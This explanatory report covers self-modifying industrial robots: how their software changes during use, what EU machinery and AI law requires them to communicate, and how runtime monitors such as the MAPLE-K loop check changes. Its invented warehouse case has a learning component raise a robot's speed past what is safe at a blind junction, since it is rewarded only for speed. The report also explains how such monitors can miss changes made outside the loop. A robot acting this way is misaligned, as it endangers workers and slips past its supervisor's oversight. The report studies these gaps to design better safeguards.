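# What a Self-Modifying Robot Should Tell Its Human Supervisor

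## Robots that change after delivery and the people who supervise them

Industrial robots have traditionally arrived with finished software. An engineer wrote the program, the manufacturer assessed the risks of running it, and the robot repeated the same motions until an engineer changed them. In a self-modifying robot, by contrast, the parameters, learned models, component configuration or program code change during use, and the manufacturer does not review each change. Every such change counts as a modification, whether it alters one number or adds a whole program.

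These robots still work under a supervisor, a person who watches one or more of them during operation and can restrict, stop or restart them. The supervisor, who is not a programmer, acts on a belief about what the robots will do next, and that belief can go out of date mid-shift without any visible sign. The practical problem is deciding which modifications the supervisor has to hear about, and how soon.

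### How the software changes

The smallest modification is a change to a parameter, a number that the program reads while it runs, such as a speed limit or a gripping force. *ROSA* (2025) is a research system for self-adapting robots that works with ROS 2, a widely used open-source framework that divides a robot's software into programs called nodes. ROSA changes a node's parameters through ROS 2's own interface while the robot is running and leaves the program's code as delivered.

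ROSA also switches components. It follows a reconfiguration plan from its knowledge base to start or kill nodes, or to activate or deactivate them, and then records which components are active. A robot could use this to replace a laser-based estimate of its position with a camera-based one when dirt covers the laser scanner. All the code in the new arrangement was on board from the start, but quite possibly nobody ever tested that combination.

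Continued training changes a learned model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots share one policy, which maps what a robot senses to what it does next. Operators mark each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. After a failure, the system takes up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the attempt ended, searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments, and trains more heavily on what the robots did in those moments. The updated policy then goes back to the fleet. On a phone-packaging task, this raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%.

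Robots in such a fleet may run different versions of the policy during training, so two machines that look identical can behave differently. Training tries to maximize the average of y, written J(θ) = E[y(τ)], where θ stands for the weights, τ for one attempt, and y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This formula does not include how close the arm came to somebody's hand, unless an operator marks a near miss as a failure. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) uses a similar loop with 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, and its policy also learns from the moments when a person took over. *SOP* (2026) applies online training to cloth folding, box assembly and shelf restocking.

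The largest step is newly generated code. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) traces its development from early systems, which had a language model write a program for one task and then discarded it, to later ones that keep programs in a library of skills for reuse. These later systems check a skill when they add it to the library but rarely check it again, so a flawed skill stays there until something revises it. In *RoboEvo²* (2026), a coding agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, makes the revisions. It receives the task, camera frames, the point of failure, relevant notes from memory and the editable skill programs, and it returns a revised program. At the end of each round, the system saves a copy of the accepted code, the memory and the current policy, which leaves more evidence of what changed than many systems would.

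In *VLRLA* (2026), the weights stay fixed during deployment, but the robot chooses its actions using a growing memory of earlier attempts and the rewards they earned. Comparing the weights before and after a work shift would show no difference, even though the robot's behaviour may have changed considerably. For supervision, it makes most sense to treat that memory as part of the learned model and any update to it as a modification.

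### What is in use and what is still research

Based on public evidence, retuning and simple switching were common practice in 2025 and 2026, continued training had reached a pilot production line, and robots that write their own code were still research systems. These divisions are uncertain because much of the evidence comes from vendors.

*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) ranks control methods on five levels and puts parameter adjustment from sensor readings on the second, just above fixed trajectories. Switching is harder to classify. A commercial robot can use the mechanism in ROS 2 to fall back on a spare component, but this differs from a robot working out its own reconfiguration, as with ROSA.

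AgiBot, a Shanghai robot maker, comes closest to continued training in production. Payne (2025), in *Agibot reinforcement learning in industrial robotics*, reported that the company put a reinforcement-learning system, which learns by trial from a score for each outcome, on a pilot line at the electronics manufacturer Longcheer. AgiBot claims that the robots learn new skills on the factory floor within tens of minutes and, according to The Robot Report, that they compensate by themselves for changes in the position of parts. Rocking Robots' *Agibot deploys reinforcement learning in industrial robotics pilot* describes the pilot's conditions as near-production. In April AGIBOT (2026) announced that its G2 robots were loading and unloading tablets on Longcheer's live lines, and it partly credited reinforcement learning for the quick set-up and stable running. That credit could apply equally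 to robots that finished learning before the shift and to robots that keep learning during it.

The same caution applies to the warehouse firm Nomagic, whose learned model may not keep learning while in use. *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model runs in live warehouses and, by the company's account, halved the human interventions that its robots caused. The term "self-learning" makes the distinction easy to miss. A footnote to the European Commission's 2020 report on AI and product safety, available in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2020)64* (2020), observes that the term had so far mostly meant learning during training.

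On generated code, *Weights or Skills?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) claims that every robot skill shipped today is in effect a replayed recording. This is probably too strong, because the claim is based on one vendor's marketplace and the survey mostly leaves out navigation, a large part of a mobile warehouse robot's work. Other sources still broadly support it. Forrester analyst Paul Miller told ITPro (*Will autonomous robotics leap forward in 2026?*) that most automation in factories and logistics either has a human at the controls or follows laboriously programmed instructions. Kube and colleagues scored 324 robot foundation models (large pretrained networks for robot control) against 149 industrial criteria and found their maturity "limited and uneven". They list robust online adaptation among the abilities that a truly generalist robot would still need.

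### Why an earlier approval stops fitting

Before delivery, the manufacturer assesses the robot's risks for certain tasks, spaces, speeds and other conditions, which are called its assessed limits. The approval applies to the software that the assessors examined, but a robot that learns afterwards is no longer running that same software.

*Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) describes the difficulty that robots taught new tasks on the job posed for TS 15066, the guidance that ISO, the international standards body, was then drafting for robots that share a workspace with people. The draft required the hardware, software, workplace and task to be in finished form before deployment, and it assumed that experts could foresee all the hazardous conditions. Neither condition holds when a worker teaches the robot a new task on the spot. A safe demonstration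 also does not guarantee that the robot will perform the task safely. The paper cites an experiment in which a robot learned to swing up a pendulum from a human example but moved its hand quite differently, because its hand and grip were unlike the human's. Assessing the demonstrated motion would not have covered the motion that the robot learned.

They proposed moving part of the assurance into operation with a runtime monitor, which is software, separate from the learning component, that checks the robot's behaviour against stated conditions and, in their scheme, also blocks violations. The monitor has to check only the behaviour the robot is currently adopting, rather than the enormous number it might adopt. The draft standard they discussed is no longer current, but their objection to approving a system as finished when it will keep changing doesn't depend on that standard's wording.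 What the monitor can catch depends on whether somebody has stated the right conditions, and a small calculation shows how that can go wrong.

### An invented warehouse

In an invented example, one supervisor oversees 20 mobile robots in a warehouse. Together the robots make 800 modifications in an eight-hour shift, an average of one every 36 seconds, and 4 of them are unsafe.

One of the four is a retuned parameter. Many times a day, Robot 7 passes through a blind junction, where shelving hides the crossing aisle. Its software has learned that crossing faster shortens delivery times, so the robot raises its speed there from 0.6 to 1.1 metres per second (m/s). A monitor that compares the new speed with the robot's general cap of 1.5 m/s does not flag the change.

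Whether the robot can stop in time depends on its stopping distance d:

d = v t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time before the brakes act, and a the deceleration. The robot travels a distance v t before it starts to brake and v²/(2a) while braking. For robot 7, t is 0.2 seconds and a is 1 m/s². At the junction it can see only 0.70 m ahead, and the margin is this distance minus the stopping distance.

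| Speed | Before braking | While braking | Stopping distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m/s (old setting) | 0.12 m | 0.18 m | 0.30 m | +0.40 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.50 m | 0.70 m | 0 |
| 1.1 m/s (new setting) | 0.22 m | 0.605 m | 0.825 m | −0.125 m |
| 1.5 m/s (general cap) | 0.30 m | 1.125 m | 1.425 m | −0.725 m |

The speed has not quite doubled, but the braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed, has more than tripled. If a person is standing 0.70 m ahead when the robot first detects them, the robot is still moving at 0.5 m/s when it reaches them. Any speed above 1.0 m/s is too fast at this spot, but the general cap allows up to 1.5 m/s.

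The calculation assumes that the person stands still. The robot needs 0.8 seconds to stop from 0.6 m/s, and someone walking towards it at 1 m/s would cover 0.8 m in that time, twice the old margin. So the old setting is safe only for a stationary person, and a real assessment would have to allow for walking.

### Why the supervisor cannot simply read the change

In the software, the junction change is a single line where 0.6 has become 1.1. The supervisor could read that line without realizing the change is dangerous, because the line doesn't include the 0.70 m of visible floor that makes it so.

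Longer programs are harder to check. Jena and colleagues rate programs as readable and weights as opaque, which is fair from a programmer's point of view. But they also point out that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether a skill written as code is safe. Checking is hard in practice too, because the effect of the code depends on the scene the robot meets. Even developers find the reading burdensome. *RoboRSI* (2026) considers a coding agent that tries to improve a household clean-up task over many runs, and people still have to go back to the logs to decide where each fix belongs. Weights can't be read the way code can. OpenVLA, one of the models in the survey by Jena and colleagues, has seven billion of them, and nobody could work out from a list of the changed weights how the robot now approaches a junction.

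Watching a robot repeatedly reveals only part of what it has learned, according to *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023). The review also describes a gap between what a robot has learned and what the person teaching it thinks it has learned. The gap is likely to be wider for the warehouse supervisor, who did not teach robot 7 and has 19 other robots to watch.

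### Who needs to know what

The supervisor needs to know quickly that robot 7 can no longer stop within the distance it sees at this junction. The supervisor can then decide what to do, such as restoring the old speed or closing the aisle to the robot. An explanation of how the learning component arrived at 1.1 m/s can come later.

A bystander, such as an order picker on foot in a crossing aisle, may never look at a screen. The robot has to signal by light or sound alone that it is coming and which way it will go. The picker may have only a second to step back, which is too little time to use the robot's history of modifications.

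The maintenance engineer inspects the robot when something seems wrong. Longer stopping distances, for example, can come from worn brakes or from a higher speed, and the engineer has to determine which before replacing parts. To do so, the engineer needs to know the current settings and which components are active, and needs a way to restore the last working configuration.

To the developer, the problem at the junction is a symptom of a fault in a learning component, which is rewarded for speed but doesn't account for sight lines. The other 19 robots may have the same fault. To fix it, the developer wants all the details the supervisor should be spared, including the training data, the exact difference between versions and the conditions for reproducing the change.

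An accident investigator, who may arrive months after a collision, has to establish which version was running at the time, what the supervisor's screen showed, and how the supervisor responded. The investigator also needs good grounds to believe that nobody has edited the record since.

One change record can serve all of them, though not in the same form, if it states what was modified, when, why, which behaviour it affects and how it was checked. The supervisor is the hardest to serve because the information has to arrive while there is still time to act. *Robotic Supervised Autonomy* (Li, 2019) distinguishes four levels of supervised autonomy. At the second and third levels, the robot needs continuous supervision, which one person can hardly give to 20 robots. At the fourth, the robot works alone and consults a human expert when it judges this necessary. Robot 7 would have to work at the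 fourth level, but the faster passage was an improvement by the only measure its learning component uses, so nothing prompts the robot to consult anyone. Something other than the learning component has to detect the change and report it to the supervisor.

The human-machine interface (HMI) is the set of screens, lights, sounds and controls through which the supervisor and the robot exchange information. It can record a change for the supervisor to read later, or it can raise an alert, a message that interrupts the supervisor because a decision may be needed now.

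A computer can sort changes between those two uses only if it has a description of the warehouse that it can process. One such description is an ontology, a formal vocabulary of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. A warehouse ontology might specify that a blind junction is a kind of junction, that every junction has a sight distance, and that a speed setting applies to a robot at a place.

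Description logics are formal languages for writing ontologies that restrict what one can express so that a computer can decide the main questions. A reasoner is a program that derives what follows from an ontology and a set of recorded facts. If those facts include the margin of −0.125 m, a reasoner could classify robot 7's new setting as unsafe, even if no list of forbidden speeds includes 1.1 m/s.

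## What the law requires a robot to communicate

The European Union's rules on what a learning robot must communicate are mostly in a machine safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. On 20 January 2027, it will replace a directive from 2006. It will require robots to communicate planned actions to operators and dangers to supervisors, and to keep certain records for the authorities. No provision plainly requires a robot to tell its supervisor what it has learned.

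The Regulation requires manufacturers to design a machine to meet the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III before they sell it. These requirements set goals and leave the technical solutions open. Much of the detail comes from harmonised standards, and a machine built to them is legally presumed to comply. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that there were still no such standards for AI in machinery in August 2026. In the meantime, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and to take the state of science and technology into account.

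### Planned actions

Section 1.1.6 of Annex III, on ergonomics, includes requirements for machines with intended "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, the manufacturer must adapt such a machine to respond to people appropriately and to communicate its planned actions to operators comprehensibly, "such as what it is going to do and why".

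This duty concerns the robot's next action, and robot 7 could arguably fulfil it without disclosing its new speed. The robot could report that it is about to cross the junction to deliver an order, which gives both the action and the reason. The supervisor would still not know that the robot now crosses almost twice as fast as before.

It's also slightly unclear whether the supervisor is entitled to the message. The Machinery Regulation defines operators as the people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine, and it defines the supervisor separately. A supervisor who stops and starts robots remotely is probably operating them. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, finds it paradoxical that a rule relies on operators for machines designed to decide without them. He would have standards specify who needs which kind of message, because he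 considers the question too technical for legislation.

### Whether a machine can say why

The words "and why" had already caused an argument in the Netherlands. *Essential H&S Requirements for Industrial Machines Equipped with Machine Learning* (Steijn, Janssens and colleagues, 2018) is a study of what the old directive lacked for machines that learn. The Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment commissioned it from the research organisation TNO. The researchers interviewed 12 experts in fields such as robot safety, AI and law, drew on a workshop with 32 participants, and drafted nine additional requirements. Six TNO experts then scored the importance of each requirement from 0 to 3, for a maximum total of 18 per requirement.

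Logging the machine's decisions got 15 points and communicating its intentions got 14. Tracing its behaviour back to data sets, test environments and decision criteria got 10. A requirement to tell users which part of an analysis came from supervised learning (from labelled examples) and which from unsupervised learning (without them) got only 3. Four of the six experts gave it 0, and the participants saw no benefit to the end user in knowing this.

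The panel was only six colleagues at one organisation, and they judged how important each requirement seemed without testing whether it prevents accidents. The difference between scores of 15 and 14 is meaningless. The low score for naming the type of learning is more persuasive, since it is hard to think of anything the warehouse supervisor would do differently after reading what type it was.

The experts agreed that a machine can indicate what it is about to do. For example, a light can show which way a robot will move, or a screen can plot its predicted positions. The experts disagreed about whether a machine can also explain why it is performing an operation. Some thought a well-programmed system would do so naturally. Others replied that such explanations were not technically possible with deep learning, so requiring them would in effect ban deep learning from industrial machines.

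Steijn and colleagues kept the aim and accepted that some forms of machine learning might have to stay out of industrial machines until people understand them better. But they dropped the word "why" because it suggested that the machine had to understand its own reasons. Their final text requires the machine to indicate its upcoming actions and give details of the information it bases them on.

The Machinery Regulation nevertheless includes "why", in a sentence very close to TNO's draft. Its phrase "task and movement space", though, matches TNO's final summary rather than the draft. These similarities make a connection plausible, but they don't show that the EU's drafters worked from the Dutch report.

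The legal duty is also limited. It applies only "where relevant", and the law mentions the robot's reason for acting only as an example of what to communicate. Under a general principle in Annex III, when the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the manufacturer has to approach it as far as possible. A manufacturer that uses deep learning could rely on this principle, whereas TNO's team was willing to keep some such machines out of factories.

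For robot 7, neither version would help much, because neither would reveal that the robot can no longer stop in time. Its reason for the new speed is that faster crossings shortened delivery times, which is true and sounds harmless. Under TNO's final wording, the robot would list the information it used, such as past delivery times and its position. An engineer might notice that the list omits sight distance, but the supervisor probably wouldn't.

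Steijn and colleagues also suggested, as an example, an end-of-day summary of everything the machine had learned, stating whether the machine still met the health and safety requirements. They did not include the summary in their final requirements. In the warehouse, it would have 800 entries and could arrive hours after robot 7 began crossing the junction too fast. It would better suit the developer or maintenance engineer, who would find the compliance check more useful than the full list.

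### Task limits and safety records

Under section 1.2.1 of Annex III, which covers control systems, the manufacturer of any machine has to prevent changes to settings or rules that could lead to hazardous situations, whether the machine or an operator makes them, including during a learning phase. Robot 7's new speed should therefore never have taken effect, and a message to the supervisor would not make it lawful. The manufacturer would have to show that the design blocks such changes, and a general cap of 1.5 m/s clearly doesn't block them.

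Machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy must meet three further requirements. The control system must not cause them to act beyond their "defined task and movement space". It must be possible to correct the machines at all times to keep them safe. The control system must also allow data to be recorded on safety-related decisions made by software that ensures a safety function.

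Robot 7 could pass the first test because it is doing the same task on the same stretch of floor, only faster. Mahler notes a further difficulty in that the user often decides what a robot does and where, and changes both frequently. A new arm or a software update may also require wider limits. The Regulation leaves it to future standards to settle how to define these limits and keep them current.

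The recording rule also has a gap, because it covers only safety functions, which serve to eliminate or reduce a risk. Software that brakes when it detects a person clearly qualifies, but a component that picks a speed to shorten deliveries probably doesn't. If it doesn't, the rule wouldn't require a record of its decision.

Section 1.1.9 comes closer to requiring a change record. Every machine has to identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of any modification to its installed software or configuration. The section is about protection against corruption, so its drafters presumably had tampering in mind. A new speed setting would still count as a configuration change in the ordinary sense, though it is less certain that updated weights would.

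### Alerts to the supervisor

Section 3.2.4 applies to autonomous mobile machinery, whether or not it learns. These are mobile machines with an autonomous mode that maintains their essential safety functions without an operator's permanent involvement. Where relevant, they must have a supervisory function, through which a supervisor receives information remotely and can give limited orders. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive.

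The information must give the supervisor "a complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning. It must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention. The duty to alert is the communication duty that best fits robot 7, because a robot that regularly enters a blind junction too fast to stop is arguably an impending danger even while the aisle is empty. But the duty is to report the situation, so the alert wouldn't have to mention the modification that caused it.

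Through the supervisory function, the supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. These orders are available only while the supervisor can see the working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. The supervisor cannot use this function to restore the old speed or close one aisle to the robot. The supervisor could stop robot 7 and call the maintenance engineer, who would need some other access to correct the setting.

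The Machinery Regulation describes this kind of supervision as "non permanent", so it doesn't require somebody to watch every robot all the time. Under Section 1.1.6, manufacturers should also avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. But as Mahler points out, the Regulation does not specify when human supervision is necessary or how to organise it. For example, it sets no maximum number of robots per supervisor. Standards, other laws or the instructions for use would have to provide these details.

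### What counts as self-evolving

The requirement to communicate planned actions and the extra limits on control systems both depend on the phrase "self-evolving behaviour", which the Regulation never defines. Mahler reasonably infers that machine learning could be one way for behaviour to evolve, but this does not settle when the learning must take place. A narrow reading covers only behaviour that changes after delivery, while a broad reading also covers behaviour produced by training, even if the manufacturer froze the model before selling the machine.

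The wording of Annex III favours the narrow reading. It requires the risk assessment to cover foreseeable hazards from the "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its lifecycle, which would be an odd way to describe a model that never changes. The purpose of the rules supports the broad reading. According to Mahler, a recital justifies the stricter treatment of these machines by "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity", and a frozen neural network can be as opaque as one that is still learning. The Commission's 2020 remark about "self-learning", which mostly meant training, also supports the broad reading.

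The difference matters most for a frozen network that detects people and triggers the brakes. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2023) lists the machinery that the Regulation subjects to stricter assessment procedures, including safety functions with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. The manufacturer of the frozen detector would need an assessment by an outside body under the broad reading, but this entry wouldn't require one under the narrow reading.

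Robot 7 qualifies either way, since it learned its new speed while in use. A robot that only switches between components it was delivered with is harder to classify.

### Changes the manufacturer did not foresee

When a manufacturer can foresee how a robot's behaviour will evolve, the risk assessment done before sale must cover the resulting hazards. The Regulation defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change after sale that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. To qualify, the change must also require either added guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or extra measures to ensure the machine's stability or mechanical strength. Whoever carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties.

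Robot 7's change probably falls outside the legal definition, even though it could injure somebody. The manufacturer planned for the robot to tune its speed, even if nobody expected 1.1 m/s at this junction. Lowering the speed would also fix the problem without a new guard.

The definition of a substantial modification excludes risky changes that the manufacturer did not foresee but that lowering a setting would fix. The original risk assessment did not consider these changes. The ban on hazardous changes in section 1.2.1 still covers them, but it is a design requirement and does not trigger a new assessment. If a robot's own change did meet the definition, it would be unclear who had carried it out, because a robot is not a legal person.

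### How the AI Act applies to machinery

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has its own communication duties for high-risk systems. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. It also requires instructions for use that describe any changes to the system that the provider determined in advance. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, and override or stop it.

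Article 14 of the EU AI Act is broader than the Machinery Regulation's supervisory function, which permits only a short list of orders. Article 13 covers planned changes but relies heavily on a document supplied with the system, which can't describe what a robot learns a year later. Neither article guarantees that a person can oversee the robot in practice.

When Mahler compared the two laws in 2024, both were due to apply to robots with learned safety functions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved machinery to a different section of the AI Act's Annex I, so Articles 13 and 14 no longer apply directly to AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to Annex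 III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Unless the Commission acts early, robots sold from January 2027 until then will have to meet Annex III without the additions.

The additions may not apply to the component that raised robot 7's speed. They will cover only high-risk AI, and the Omnibus excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation from the definition of a safety component. The definition does include AI whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. Robot 7's learning component was built to optimise performance, and it did so, but it made the robot dangerously fast. A manufacturer could argue that the component worked as designed and never malfunctioned. That argument would fit the wording of the law but would be hard to defend after a collision.

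The two laws also differ on records:

| Record | How long it must be available | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Five years after the upload | Machinery Regulation, 1.2.1 |
| Safety-related decisions in self-evolving machines | One year after collection | Machinery Regulation, 1.2.1 |
| Evidence of changed software or configuration | No period stated | Machinery Regulation, 1.1.9 |
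| Event logs of high-risk AI systems | At least six months | AI Act, Article 19 |

Mahler expected the different periods to cause practical problems for companies that had to follow both laws. The Commission can now align the periods, because the new machinery requirements must reflect Article 19, among other provisions.

Under the Machinery Regulation, both kinds of record in section 1.2.1 are only for demonstrating compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The supervisor gets no information from them during the shift. If an accident investigator needed decision data 14 months after it was collected, the manufacturer might already have lawfully deleted it. Mahler adds that other laws might require disclosure for other purposes, but disclosure is possible only if the data still exists.

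### What IEEE 7001 and ISO 10218 add

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2021, grades transparency from 0 to 5 separately for each audience, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. For users, written documentation meets a low level, and a system that can explain its latest action on request meets a higher one. Separate grades suit the warehouse, where a picker and an investigator need different information, but the standard does not set the level that a particular robot must reach.

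The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, focuses on protective functions and the information that manufacturers and installers supply with a robot. It also includes the guidance on shared workspaces from TS 15066. The standard mainly covers robot arms, so a delivery vehicle like robot 7 would mostly follow other standards. It still relies largely on an assessment made before work starts.

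### Limiting what the robot may learn

A manufacturer can reduce the need for explanations by restricting what the robot can change. Steijn and colleagues give the example of a robot arm. A traditional arm repeats the same movement and uses only a small part of its reach. An arm that learns might use all of it, which leaves less safe space for people nearby. Restricting where the arm may try new movements gives people some of that space back. The TNO experts gave this kind of limit 14 points, the same as communicating intentions.

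Section 1.1.2 of the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to eliminate hazards or minimise risks through design, then to take protective measures against the risks that remain, and only then to inform users about any risks still left. A manufacturer therefore cannot substitute an explanation for a limit it could have built in.

For robot 7 this is the right order. With a local cap of 0.9 m/s, the robot would stop within 0.585 m, leaving 0.115 m between it and a stationary person. It would also keep part of the time it had gained. Unlike an explanation, the cap does not depend on the supervisor noticing a message, understanding it and acting before the next crossing.

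But a limit only covers dangers that somebody described in advance. Steijn and colleagues give the example of a welding robot that has learned to treat welding as low-risk because no incident has occurred. There were no incidents because the workers always wore protective goggles. The robot might then start welding before the workers have put their goggles on, while staying within its permitted task and movement space.

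Limits can also go out of date. The junction cap assumes 0.70 m of visible floor. If somebody leaves a pallet there that cuts the visible distance to 0.50 m, a robot moving at 0.9 m/s would need 0.085 m more than that to stop. This problem doesn't involve learning, so a list of the robot's modifications would not reveal it.

The manufacturer should set limits that block any change whose danger it can calculate in advance. The supervisor can then focus on changes that no limit covers and on limits whose assumptions no longer hold.

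## How a robot's changes are detected and recorded

Before a screen can show the supervisor a modification, the robot's software has to detect and record it. In many self-adapting robots, the natural place to do this is the adaptation manager, a separate program that monitors the software driving the robot and determines when to change it.

### The loop that changes the robot

The most common design for an adaptation manager is MAPE-K, a pattern that IBM introduced in the early 2000s. The letters stand for the manager's four steps, which are monitor, analyse, plan and execute, and for knowledge, the store of data that the steps share. In these steps, the manager collects readings from the robot and its surroundings, works out what has gone wrong, chooses a response, and sends the new settings or commands to the robot.

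On robot 7, Monitor would time each trip through the blind junction, and Analyse would find that the trips take longer than the schedule allows. Plan would then propose a speed of 1.1 m/s instead of 0.6 m/s, and Execute would write the new speed into the robot's settings.

The usual design keeps the manager apart from the software it manages, so engineers can develop and verify it separately. Small robots can't always run a separate manager. The low-cost ground vehicle in *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) runs the loop inside its ordinary control cycle, because a separate manager would add too much delay and use too much of its processing capacity. That probably makes changes harder to record, since they no longer pass through one well-defined interface.

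Basic MAPE-K has no step specifically for checking that the plan is safe. The Execute step would apply robot 7's new speed just as it would any other.

### Checking a change before it takes effect

RoboSAPIENS, an EU-funded research project that began in January 2024, adds a step called Legitimate between Plan and Execute, turning MAPE-K into MAPLE-K. This step tests whether the robot would still do its job safely after the change. The tests run on a digital twin, a simulation kept synchronized with the real robot, and if necessary on the robot itself. *Robotic safe adaptation in unprecedented situations* (Larsen, Ali and colleagues, 2024) describes the project's plan.

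In *Formal Architectural Patterns for Adaptive Robotic Software*, Baxter, van Acker and colleagues specify how the steps interact. When Plan finishes, it calls Legitimate to verify the result. If Legitimate accepts the plan, Execute starts. If not, Plan has to produce another. They keep the two steps separate because Plan may use a neural network, whose output can't always be guaranteed to meet safety requirements. Legitimate therefore must not be a neural network. A further adaptation loop may also modify Plan over time, but Legitimate must stay fixed.

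For robot 7, Legitimate would reject 1.1 m/s because the robot couldn't stop within the visible floor. Plan might then propose 0.9 m/s, which would pass. This works only if somebody has given Legitimate the sight-distance rule. With only the general speed cap, it would accept 1.1 m/s.

MAPLE-K also has a trustworthiness checker between the loop and the robot's control software. The checker contains runtime monitors and must establish that the loop carried out its verification, for example by requiring a certificate. Larsen and colleagues include it because Legitimate could approve a plan based on wrong assumptions. If a misplaced pallet blocked part of the view at the junction, Legitimate's approval of 0.9 m/s would rest on an outdated distance, but a checker that used the robot's current view could still prevent the crossing.

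The checker also covers experiments that the loop requests. In one of the project's test cases, a research ship has to sail in a zigzag to collect data about its own motion. This is safe only when there is enough room around the ship.

These two safeguards are less independent than they look. A reviewer objected, in comments the journal published, that both use the same sensors. Larsen and colleagues concede in a footnote that the design can't solve this, which is why they put "guarantee" in quotation marks. Engineers also specify both components in one language, TrustLang, using the properties and assumptions they defined at the start, according to a project report on CORDIS, the EU's database of research results. If they forgot about sight lines at that stage, both safeguards could let robot 7 through.

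The Legitimate step also checks only the plans it receives. If robot 7 adjusts its speed within its own navigation software, the loop produces no plan for Legitimate to check. A manufacturer would have to send every learning component's proposed changes through Legitimate, or at least have Monitor check the settings for changes made outside the loop.

### What RoboSAPIENS has built and tested

Baxter and colleagues ran the whole loop on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot for teaching and research. Debris on the robot can block part of its laser scanner's view and leave its map incomplete. Analyse estimates which directions are blocked by averaging over recent scans, and Plan finds the shortest series of spins that lets the robot see the missing regions. If Legitimate rejects the plan, the robot uses a safe default plan.

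The loop detected blockages and changed the robot's movement in response, which let the robot navigate in many scenarios with much of its view blocked, though more slowly. The researchers give no success rates, so this is evidence that the design can work, but not of how reliably it works.

Tests on the physical robot also revealed a problem that had not appeared in simulation. Scanner noise looked like brief blockages, so the robot sometimes spun unnecessarily. In a warehouse, each of these episodes could add a change record, and the supervisor would have to separate these false alarms from real problems.

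The project also works on keeping the runtime monitor current. When a robot changes, the conditions that the monitor checks may have to change too, but restarting the monitor to update them erases its stored history, such as the time of the robot's last maintenance. Each robot in the warehouse makes an average of 40 modifications per shift, or one every 12 minutes. If even a fraction of them required a restart, the monitor could hardly enforce a rule that covers 12 hours.

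*DynSRV* (Kristensen, Wright and colleagues) presents a language for monitors that accept new conditions while running. In the slowest test, a monitor processed 100,000 events in under 350 milliseconds. That is fast enough for most purposes, but the tested condition only checked whether two inputs were both true, and the inputs came from a file. A more serious limitation is that a new condition may depend on history the monitor hasn't stored. If the condition refers to the last 50 crossings, for example, the monitor may give no verdict until the robot has made 50 more. The benchmark counts a missing verdict as true, which is harmless in a speed test, but a change record should never present "not yet known" as a pass.

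*Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) describes a digital twin that supports Monitor and Analyse by flagging states outside the range it has learned. The researchers evaluated it on two industrial cases, one from the Spanish robot maker PAL Robotics. This kind of detector might flag robot 7 for moving unusually fast at the junction. It might also flag a harmless new route, because it detects unusual states, which aren't necessarily dangerous.

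There is still little evidence from working factories. In July 2025, *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) described the RoboSAPIENS project as in an early phase of implementing the loop. The project scheduled the validation of its platform for months 21 to 36 (September 2025 to December 2026), on four use cases that it calls "lab-scale". Even good results would not show how well the loop works during an ordinary warehouse shift.

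### Describing what changed

Once the software detects a modification, it has to describe it. The most direct description is the difference in code or parameters, in this case 0.6 replaced by 1.1. This description is exact, and the maintenance engineer needs it to restore the old setting. But the same description could apply to a harmless change in a long, open aisle.

A difference in behaviour is easier to interpret. Engineers run the old and new versions through the same test scenarios and compare what happens. Here are three possible scenarios for robot 7, with a crossing 3.3 m long:

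| Scenario | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| The junction is empty | Crosses in 5.5 s | Crosses in 3.0 s |
| A box is visible 2 m ahead | Stops with 1.70 m to spare | Stops with 1.175 m to spare |
| A person is standing 0.70 m ahead | Stops with 0.40 m to spare | Hits the person at 0.5 m/s |

If the test suite included only the empty junction and the box, the new version would look like an improvement, because it saves 2.5 seconds and still stops well before the box. The danger shows up only because someone thought to add a test with a person just around the corner.

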